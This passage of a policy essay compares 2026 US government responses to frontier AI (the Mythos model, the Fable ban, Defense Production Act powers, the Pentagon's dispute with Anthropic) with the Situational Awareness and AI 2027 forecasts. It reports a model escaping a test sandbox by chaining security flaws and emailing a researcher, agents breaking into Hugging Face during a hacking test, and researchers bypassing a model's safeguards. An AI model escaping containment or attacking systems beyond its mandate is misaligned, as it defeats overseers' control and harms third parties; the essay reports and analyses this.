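Kannegieter also warned that leaders who think the race will be over in a few years can justify almost anything, and compared this with the red scares and the domino theory of the Cold War. The warning supports Aschenbrenner's forecast of government action, because officials would act on the timeline they believed in and could start The Project even if that timeline was wrong.

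### Mythos and the return of pre-release review

Anthropic's Mythos model comes closest so far to the demonstrations Aschenbrenner had in mind. Researchers put it in a restricted environment and told it to try to break out. It combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. Anthropic gave the model to about 40 organizations so they could repair their software, but didn't release it to the public. Logan Graham, who led the company's testing team, expected competitors to have similar abilities within six to eighteen months.

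The administration then revived the idea of government review of new models, which its own officials had mocked. According to Platformer, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120, and began discussing an executive order that might create a formal review. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of the US AI Safety Institute. On June 2, Trump signed an order that, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), set up a framework for voluntary vetting of the most powerful models.

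The order came at most two months after Mythos was announced. Nobody had died, and the evidence of danger was a list of software flaws and a company's account of how its model had found them. Aschenbrenner was therefore right that a demonstration could quickly change minds in Washington. But this one led only to early access, which is the weakest form of government involvement and was voluntary in this case.

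*AI 2027* correctly expected hacking to interest officials most, but it was less accurate about secrecy. FutureSearch compares Anthropic's restrictions to the small group that knows about Agent-2. But Anthropic published its findings, so the public learned of the model's abilities from the company, not from a whistleblower. The team's reply about investors has held up. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, at a valuation of $965 billion, before it had released a version of Mythos for general use. However, the company released one in June as its main commercial product, which Harms and Leicht would have predicted.

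### What the fight over Fable was about

That version, Claude Fable 5, appeared on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified the government several times without objection. On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials with a report on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and accessed capabilities that threatened national security. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* adds that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on Friday.

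That same day the government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone. Some customers' automated work stopped halfway through a task, and companies hurried to replace Fable with rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. On Saturday Sacks, who had left the White House by then, accused Anthropic of recklessness. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that top officials didn't expect a quick settlement.

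The dispute ended within three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and by July 1 it had lifted the restrictions on Fable too. Anthropic and OpenAI pressed for a settled review process so they would know in advance what the government would object to.

Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that *AI 2027* predicted "something like the fight over Fable". The two are loosely similar. In both, the executive branch acts without Congress, mainly fears what foreigners might do with the model, and suddenly decides it has been too relaxed about a model that officials have known about for some time. But *AI 2027* contains no ban on a released model. Agent-3-mini goes on sale despite the bioweapons risk and its safeguards hold, whereas Fable was banned after someone found a way around its safeguards.

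Fable also complicates the idea that industry advisers hold the government back, because a leading technology company prompted the intervention. That company succeeded overnight, while OpenBrain's rivals fail in *AI 2027*. The industry's advice to a president depends on which company gives it and which would suffer. The older argument about the goose and its golden eggs may still help explain the quick reversal, since every day of the ban cost American firms money and sent some of them to Chinese suppliers.

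Fable is limited evidence for two reasons. The administration was already in a long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so it might have treated another company more gently. The order also concerned who could use the models and gave officials no say in what Anthropic trained next, a power both forecasts predict they will eventually have.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the cryptography announcement

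In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Aschenbrenner had listed autonomous hacking by AI among the possible shocks. The break-in was also the 2026 event closest to the fear in *AI 2027* that AIs would act against their developers' wishes.

Yet the visible response was slower than in June and came through ordinary law enforcement. In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in a consumer protection inquiry begun that summer. It wanted documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The companies'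 voluntary White House Accord with Trump dates from September 29, but the timing doesn't show that the break-in prompted it.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) names no algorithms and describes no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption faster, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

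| Event in 2026 | Government response | Delay | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview announced, April | Opposition to wider access; executive order on June 2 | Two months at most to the order | Voluntary review |
| Report of a way past Fable's safeguards, June 11 | Ban on use by foreign nationals | One day | Compulsory, but lifted within three weeks |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Federal subpoenas confirmed in October; California lawsuit in November | About three and four months | Investigation and litigation |
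| Cryptographic weaknesses announced, December 5 | National Security Agency warning on December 2 | Response came before the public announcement | Advice to network operators |

The cryptography announcement most closely matches how information reaches the government in *AI 2027*. A company uses a model the public can't access to find something alarming, then tells the executive branch, and officials improve security while the company continues its work. The announcement is too recent to count as evidence that stronger government action won't follow.

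Washington responded most strongly to a specific claim that foreigners could misuse a model already on sale. When agents escaped their test environment and attacked another company, the incident led to subpoenas and a lawsuit. Four events under one administration can't establish a rule, but they fit Aschenbrenner's picture of a government that responds more readily to foreign threats than to the fear of losing control of AI. They fit the early part of *AI 2027* equally well, but nothing has yet happened that matches the later part, in which fear of the AI itself helps to put officials into management.

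### Contracts without control

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, more than a year before the date *AI 2027* gives for such work. OpenAI, Google and xAI received contracts of the same size. The scenario also expected bureaucracy to slow the use of AI, but according to eWeek, special forces used Claude in January 2026, six months after Anthropic's award, during the raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. OpenAI later expanded its contract, according to FutureSearch.

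The Pentagon's four $200 million contracts are small by the standards of either forecast. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain revenue of $35 billion in 2026, so one contract would be about 0.6% of that even if the Pentagon spent it all in one year. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and one trillion is 1,250 times the four contracts' combined $800 million.

The Pentagon can attach conditions to its purchases, but it is such a small customer that a developer with tens of billions of dollars in other revenue can afford to refuse them. OpenBrain gives in to the government's conditions mainly because it fears what else the executive branch could do to it. Defense spending would be stronger evidence about The Project if the department asked Congress to pay for training clusters or a secure research site, because the government would then have something the companies need.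 Contracts to use existing models could multiply many times over without bringing officials closer to running the research.

### Where the dates stand in December 2026

Washington got involved earlier than *AI 2027* expected, but so far it has done much less than Aschenbrenner predicts for 2028.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*: the mood in Washington turns somber | 2026/27 | Partly true since Mythos |
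| *Situational Awareness*: The Project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | The window has opened; the companies have not merged |
| *AI 2027*: direct defense contracts | Late 2026 | Happened in July 2025 |
| *AI 2027*: a leading company withholds a strong hacking model | January 2027 | Happened in April 2026, but in public |
| *AI 2027*: the President considers nationalization and adds security terms instead | February 2027 | Not yet due |
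| *AI 2027*: officials join the company's management | October 2027 | Not yet due |

The rest of *AI 2027* may not arrive early, even though its contracts and hacking models did. In the scenario, the government moves from security terms to shared management in eight months because AI research speeds up enormously during that time. If that acceleration comes later, officials could spend years relying on voluntary reviews and occasional bans. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, and on that schedule the scenario's October date is still possible.

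Aschenbrenner's atomic bomb analogy gives a rough range of dates for the full project he forecasts, with Mythos as the starting point. If Mythos corresponds to Einstein's letter of 1939, a delay of a little over two years puts the full project in the middle of 2028. If it corresponds to the British report of March 1941, the nine-month delay ends in January 2027. Both dates fall inside his window. The British report is the closer parallel in one respect, because officials learned from it that a bomb could be built, and Mythos gave officials in 2026 a working example. But the nine months after that report ended with the attack on Pearl Harbor, and none of the shocks of 2026 was comparable. The later date is more plausible, and AI would already be doing the research by then if Lifland and colleagues are right.

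## Which legal powers could put the government in charge

A president who became convinced in 2027 that superintelligence was close would need a legal way to act. In *AI 2027*, officials amend a contract to get seats on the Oversight Committee, and in the slowdown ending the President uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to move rivals' compute to OpenBrain. Aschenbrenner's scenario relies on companies merging more or less willingly and Congress providing the money. Some version of each route exists in American law, but most require the companies' consent, which one company refused to give the Pentagon in 2026.

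### What the Defense Production Act allows

The DPA dates from the Korean War, and its main powers are easy to confuse because two very different ones share Title I.

| Part of the act | What the President can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priorities | Put a government order ahead of a company's other orders | Routine defense purchases, including software |
| Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | Make a company accept an order; decide who gets materials, services and facilities | Aluminum and copper in the Korean War; medical supplies during Covid |
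| Title III | Expand production with loans, purchases and purchase commitments | Up to $150 million for oil refineries in October 2026 |
| Title VII | Demand information; approve cooperation among competitors | President Biden's reporting rules for AI companies |

The priority power is well established. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that for AI it would let the government go ahead of other customers for a product they can already buy. The allocation power is much broader, covering "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President considers necessary. A data center is a facility and cloud computing is a service, so a president's lawyers could argue that the power covers both. But governments have barely used this power since the Korean War, and courts have had little chance to define its limits.

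The biggest uncertainty is whether the government can make a company produce something it doesn't already sell. Some federal agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, argues that Congress would have had to write that power clearly into the Defense Production Act, and didn't. The act's regulations let a company refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Courts are also suspicious when the executive branch finds vast powers in vague wording, and the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs on that ground. Courts could raise the same objection if the government used the act to direct all AGI research, since that would also be a vast power.

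Willful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. The fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the prison term might deter its executives.

### In force until December 11

The President can use these powers only while Congress keeps renewing them. Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in the fall of 2025. During the second lapse, the status of the powers to give contracts priority and to finance industrial projects was uncertain, according to Inside Government Contracts.

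The act is in force in early December 2026 but is due to expire on December 11. A stopgap spending law, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2026), extended it from September 30. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the act for five years. A few sections never expire, including those that provide for the review of foreign investments and give competitors some protection from antitrust law when they cooperate at the government's request.

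*AI 2027* has the President use the DPA in November 2027, so its forecast depends on Congress renewing the act at least once more. Congress will probably do so, since the military relies on the priority power for ordinary purchases. But using the act against an AI company could make renewal harder. When the Pentagon threatened to do so in February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that it would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

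### Moving chips without seizing them

The original Defense Production Act included a power to requisition property. Congress let that power lapse in 1953, so the act no longer gives the President a clear way to take a rival's chips and sell them to OpenBrain.

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president a better way to control who uses AI chips than seizing them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's contract has a DX rating, the higher of the act's two priority levels. Under the DPA regulations, a company with a rated order passes the rating on to its suppliers, who must serve it before their other customers. OpenBrain could place DX-rated orders for computing time with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at their usual prices. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from such companies, these orders could leave OpenBrain's rivals short of compute.

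Under this method, OpenBrain could order only what it needed to fill the government's order, so the government would have to be buying the AI research itself and not just access to a finished model. The method also wouldn't easily reach chips that a rival owns and uses only for its own work, because that company isn't selling computing time. The President would need the allocation power to reach those chips. A government that wanted to concentrate compute would probably still start with this method, because it relies on the part of the act that companies obey every day.

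The story relies on the consent of the rival chief executives, which would keep their companies from suing the government. But Google and Meta have outside shareholders, who could still sue directors for giving up most of the company's compute in return for token payments. A permanent section of the DPA shields companies from claims for damages that result from complying with an order under the act, so the President in the story has a reason to issue an order even to executives who have already agreed. It is less clear that a court would protect directors who had negotiated the order themselves.

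### Truman and the steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No law authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize companies in labor disputes. In June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Defense Production Act then included a requisition power, which the administration had considered too slow for the emergency. The act no longer does, so a president who wanted to seize an AI company today would have less statutory support than Truman had.

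Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. Congress's decisions about AI in the next year or two could therefore affect whether courts would uphold a later seizure. If Congress gave a regulator the power to block dangerous models but not to take over companies, the companies' lawyers would argue that it had chosen not to allow takeovers.

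Even after the steel case, two older laws let the President take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses certain military orders. One is a section of the Selective Service Act of 1948, and the other applies in wartime or when war is imminent. Congress wrote both with factories in mind, and nobody has tested whether a data center counts as a plant, or a trained model as a plant's product.

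A court's ruling might also come too late. The Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule against Truman, which was fast. In the slowdown ending, AI makes OpenBrain's research 20 times faster in November 2027, so eight weeks would bring about three years of ordinary progress. The race could be over before the companies won their chips back. A judge can sometimes issue a temporary order within days, and Rozenshtein expects a company facing a DPA order to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge for such relief. It is hard to predict whether a judge would grant it while the President was warning of a national emergency.

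### Paying for what it takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This requirement does less to stop a takeover than the steel case, because a company whose property is lawfully taken can usually get money but not its property back. The money can also take years to arrive. The government took over coal mines in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in 1951 the Supreme Court upheld one mining company's award of $2,241.26 for its losses.

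The government might have to pay for model weights even if it only copied them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment, and weights are highly valuable trade secrets.

Buying Anthropic alone would cost $965 billion at its May 2026 valuation, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. A court might find that figure hard to use. The company would argue that superintelligence was months away and the business was worth far more than that. The government could reply that a technology too dangerous for private hands had much less commercial value. Either way, the price would be enormous, which gives officials a good reason to prefer contracts and vetoes.

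### A committee written into a contract

*AI 2027* sets up its Oversight Committee through an other transaction agreement (OTA). The ordinary purchasing rules mostly don't apply to OTAs, so the Pentagon and a company can negotiate who owns the results, how they share data and how the work is managed. They could agree to create a joint committee, give officials votes on it, and list the decisions that need its approval. This wouldn't be especially unusual, since the Pentagon already requires many foreign-owned contractors to seat outside directors it approves before they can do classified work.

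A committee set up under an OTA still needs the company's consent, because its authority comes from the company's promise. If the company breaks that promise, the government's natural remedies are to stop paying or end the agreement. The DPA can't easily replace that consent, because it lets the President order materials, services and facilities, and a vote on what a company trains next isn't obviously any of these.

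*AI 2027*'s choice of an OTA was a good guess. Anthropic described its July 2025 award from the Pentagon as a two-year prototype OTA, so the Pentagon's 2026 attempt to rewrite the terms of that relationship is a fairly direct test of the scenario's legal mechanism.

### A merger by invitation

Aschenbrenner's "voluntary" merger has stronger legal support than his essay provides. Rivals that pool their research would normally risk an antitrust case, but the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government approve voluntary agreements among competitors and gives them a defense if they are sued. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies. The provision is permanent, so it would remain in force if the rest of the act lapsed.

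An agreement like that could cover shared security, safety research or even a joint training run, but it wouldn't merge the companies. A merger would still need approval from their boards and, in most cases, their shareholders. The administration could decline to challenge the merger, but it couldn't approve it on their behalf.

A president could use existing powers to encourage a merger, but only Congress could pay for The Project on the scale Aschenbrenner describes. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* explains that under the stopgap law, the Pentagon can't begin a project that had no funding in fiscal 2026. Aschenbrenner's window for The Project opens in late 2026, but the Pentagon couldn't use stopgap funding to start it before December 11. The law makes an exception of up to $2.85 billion for national security computer systems, which is about 0.3% of the first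 trillion he expects Congress to provide. The loans and purchases in Title III of the DPA are smaller still. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced a program of up to $150 million.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

Anthropic had relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the military from using its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon originally accepted both restrictions, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

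On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him a deadline to agree, which Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War with Anthropic* (2026) gives as 5:01 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic refused, it could lose its contract. Officials also threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk or to use the DPA to get its products without its agreement, as Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*.

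The Pentagon's spokesman agreed that the uses Anthropic feared would be unlawful, so the dispute was less about any planned operation than about who would decide what the military could do with the model. The Pentagon wanted to be bound only by the law, not by the contractual limits Anthropic sought.

Rozenshtein considered two orders that Hegseth might issue under the DPA. The milder one would require Anthropic to supply the existing model without the contractual limits. The government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, thought neither argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government.

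The harsher order would make Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restraints built into the model. This looks much more like demanding a new product. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and a magistrate judge in New York refused to order it. The FBI relied on a weaker law than the DPA, so the Pentagon would have a better case. But forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. Courts haven't settled whether choosing how a model behaves is like editing a publication. If it is, the order would compel a company to express values it rejects.

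In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee influences what OpenBrain trains and, in the slowdown ending, must approve changes to the document that governs the models' behavior. Those decisions resemble the harsher order. The DPA is strongest when the government wants an existing model and weakest when it wants to direct the next one, which is the main thing it would want during an intelligence explosion.

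### The label and the courts

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. He didn't carry out his threat to use the DPA, which had always been hard to reconcile with the supply-chain threat. As Rozenshtein pointed out, using the DPA would mean treating Claude as essential to national defense, while labeling the company a supply-chain risk meant treating Claude as a danger.

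The formal decision, on March 3, was narrower than the announcement. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* argued that Hegseth's original version would have amounted to "corporate murder", but that the official one wouldn't be too disruptive. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government more often gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile foreign governments, as Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. In April *The Atlantic* published *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, which introduced general readers to a question that mostly forecasters had discussed until then.

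The legal analysts Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, expected the Pentagon to lose quickly and called the designation "political theater" that would not hold up. They were half right, because Hegseth had used two different laws and the courts split.

In late August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. On September 25, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's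 concern that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

The majority relied on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. It found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude in Pentagon systems posed the kind of risk the law covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

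Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in late November that the full court would probably agree to hear Anthropic's case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Under the current rulings, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors run, but can't forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic in their other business.

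### What the refusal means for the scenarios

The Pentagon won an important case but was left with less access to Claude than it had before. The label let the Pentagon punish Anthropic, which estimates the cost at billions of dollars in lost business, but it gave officials no say over what the company trains or sells to others. Anthropic's fundraising in May suggests that the label did little to deter investors.

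So the contract route in *AI 2027* can fail at its first step. Anthropic faced most of the threats that lead OpenBrain to accept each new condition, yet it refused a demand much smaller than seats in its management. By October 2027, a scandal has turned the public against OpenBrain, which weakens its position, but it also has the strongest model in the world by several months. If the Pentagon expelled OpenBrain, its own forces would have to rely on suppliers with weaker models, so exclusion would be a poor threat and officials would have more reason to try the DPA.

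The threats may have worked better on other companies. By late February other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. Baker observes that a legal power can give the government enough leverage without being invoked. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the September ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling survives, the next company may give in without a public fight, which would fit Cheng and Katzke's picture of gradual control.

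### Shares without control, and control without shares

The government has also been buying stakes in companies. In June 2026 a Senate defense panel proposed limiting the Pentagon's direct investments, creating an oversight board and requiring regular briefings, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*. Senators evidently expected the practice to continue.

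A government stake in an AI company would be closer to literal nationalization than anything in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, but it might give the government little control. When the government bought almost 10% of Intel in 2025, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the existing directors on most matters.

US Steel is a more useful precedent. In June 2025 Trump allowed the Japanese company Nippon Steel to buy it on condition that the American government receive a "golden share". The share, for which the government paid nothing, gives the President a veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing some plants, and lets the government choose a director. Trump didn't have to seize the company, as Truman had tried to do with the steel mills before losing in court. He could demand the veto because US Steel's owners needed his approval for the sale.

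That approval came through the review of foreign investments, one of the parts of the DPA that never expire. AI companies also raise money abroad, though the review covers small passive investments less easily than full purchases. They also need other things from Washington, including permits, access to electricity and permission to export. A president who wanted something like the Oversight Committee would do best to ask for it when a company needed one of these, and in *AI 2027* the executives hope for such favors.

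### The Accord and three bills

On September 29 Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

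The companies will therefore choose their auditors before they know the minimum standards. More importantly, the auditors will work for the companies, not the government. The auditors could give officials better information, which OpenBrain's overseers badly lack, but they can't stop a training run. The Accord gives the government slightly more control than briefings do, which is still near the bottom of the range.

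Congress could also give the government new powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals that members had put forward by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least restrictive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. That would replace improvised bans like the one on Fable with a regular procedure, and the decision would come before customers depended on the model. It would do less about the main danger in *AI 2027*, which comes from models that OpenBrain uses internally and never releases.

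The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closer to that danger. It would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits resemble the ceiling in Plan A, but they would not bind China.

| Measure | Degree of control | Closest scenario |
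|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" demand, February | Conditions in a contract | *AI 2027* in early 2027, but the company refuses |
| DPA threat, February | Compelled supply; threatened only | The compute plans in *AI 2027* |
| Supply-chain label, March | Exclusion from military work, with no control over research | None |
| Federal shareholdings | Part ownership, often with little control | The shares lever in *Soft Nationalization* |
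| White House Accord, September | Private auditors; voluntary | The mild levers in *Soft Nationalization* |
| FRONTIER Act | Power to block dangerous models | *Soft Nationalization* |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | *Soft Nationalization* |
| SAFE AI Act | Officials inside the company; limits on the pace of progress | Plan A, without China |

No measure in the table would merge companies, transfer chips or give officials a vote in management, and most fit the scenarios in which companies stay private. They would also take effect at the ordinary pace of legislation. Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, its main provisions would begin in July 2028. Superintelligence arrives seven months before that in the race ending of *AI 2027*. A president who wanted to act sooner would have to use the contracts and the Korean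 War law already available.

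## Whether officials could run or oversee the work

A president with full legal authority over an AI company could still fail to control it. The researchers might leave, or stay and work more slowly. Foreign spies might already be inside the company. Officials might also have no source of information about the models except the company that built them and the models themselves.

### Know-how that nobody can seize

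In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard sets the law aside, assumes that a determined government will eventually get its way, and asks how much the company would still be worth. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, thinks steel mills and shipyards are poor precedents because AI has no settled recipe. Training runs succeed or disappoint for reasons the staff can't explain, and the methods keep changing. Much of the knowledge is unwritten, and a handful of researchers can determine whether a company leads or trails. They can move to a rival whenever they like, and a surprising number are already worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Meta hired some of them with enormous pay packages and still hadn't caught up with the leaders when jhallard wrote.

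The essay describes a fictional escalation between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon first gets an existing model without contractual limits, but rivals have better ones within months. It then gets the newest model and discovers that the refusals are trained into the weights, so it forces Anthropic to retrain it. The staff obey, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four senior people leave within a month, probably starting with alignment researchers, and the reorganizations that follow slow everyone else. When investors become alarmed, the government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats and more classified work, which splits the staff into those with clearances and those without. By the end, officials control the company, but it is no longer at the frontier.

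Events since February 2026 don't support the financial part of this story, because investors were still eager to fund Anthropic three months after the Pentagon threatened it. The claim about staff is untested, because the Pentagon never made Anthropic retrain Claude, the step that drives people out in jhallard's version.

The working conditions that *Situational Awareness* describes in The Project, including constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave", would severely test researchers' willingness to work. Restrictions on leaving could stop them from quitting, but couldn't make them work 80-hour weeks. In jhallard's story, the government puts pressure on one company and its competitors hire the people who quit. If the merger Aschenbrenner predicts brought all the leading American companies into The Project, those people would instead have to retire, go abroad or work on open models.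 Many might prefer to stay, because by jhallard's own account they care more about the mission and interesting problems than about another million dollars.

*AI 2027* instead replies that the staff will soon matter less. When OpenBrain loses people to the clearance rules in May 2027, the loss is "only somewhat costly". By June most of the remaining humans can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still help to choose experiments, but they know this will last only a few more months. jhallard accepts that automation could undo the whole objection. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with automated research looks more like a defense contractor, and the government has decades of experience with those. Officials could wait for that automation, which the essay calls "nationalization by patience".

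In *AI 2027*, staff protests in October persuade the White House to keep OpenBrain's chief executive. This is puzzling because AI is already doing nearly all the research, so a strike would hardly slow it. The protests could still work politically, since the administration is in the middle of a scandal and needs people who can explain the system, but the scenario gives no reason for the White House's decision.

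Automation also leaves alignment researchers as important as before, because somebody has to judge whether an AI is lying about its research. Only ten of the 200 OpenBrain employees who know what Agent-2 can do work on alignment. The alignment researchers whom jhallard expects to quit first come from this group, and some of the safety sympathizers whom OpenBrain pushes out in May probably do too. A takeover could therefore leave the pace of research almost unchanged while removing the people best able to check it.

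### Security takes longer than a takeover

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the firm Gladstone AI examine how a national superintelligence project could succeed or fail. They spent twelve months on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including researchers and executives at the top AI companies, intelligence professionals, former government hackers and constitutional lawyers. They also toured data centers with former special forces operators.

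They describe weaknesses in four areas:

- **Supply chain.** American data centers use important Chinese components, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving production home would take years, and a project built from today's parts could install compromised equipment in its own secure site.
- **The companies.** The Harrises think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every frontier company. A culture of moving fast makes strict security unpopular.
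- **Control of the AI.** A superintelligence that behaves unpredictably would be useless for defense, and controlling one may turn out to be impossible.
- **Oversight.** Nobody designed the existing checks and balances for this much concentrated power. The Harrises want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use the technology alone.

They also found that officials know little about what happens inside the companies. A former researcher told them that the government isn't allowed to talk to people at the companies, which try to crack down on technical staff they suspect of talking to it. Because China spies on American companies and American agencies don't, the Harrises conclude that the Chinese government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the US government does.

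Outsiders can't easily check the claim that every company is compromised, because it relies heavily on anonymous interviews and the published version has redactions. The warning about timing doesn't depend on that claim, because designing chips and building secure data centers takes years in any case. The Harrises argue that nobody can add security at the end, which is a serious problem for a project that officials create in a hurry, as they do in both forecasts.

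In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain quickly makes its model weights harder to steal by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centers. The Agent-3 weights fill about 10 terabytes, and another theft like the first would now take more than three months, at no more than about 1.3 megabytes a second. American intelligence would have time to notice, and the research slows only a little. But slow connections can't stop an employee from telling someone an idea, and they don't help against compromised equipment. *AI 2027* does not guarantee that they would stop China if it spent $1 billion and assigned 1,000 experts to the theft.

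Merging the companies might not make the secrets safer either. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares one project with several. A single project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems to defend. It would also be a more valuable target, so China would probably attack it harder and sooner, perhaps before the defenses were ready. A large enough project could also have more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought couldn't tell which effect would be larger.

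### What a safer project would need

Good security keeps outsiders away from a dangerous model but doesn't help managers decide whether to keep building it. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* covers those decisions. She drew on interviews with experts and took no position on whether the government should or would centralize the work.

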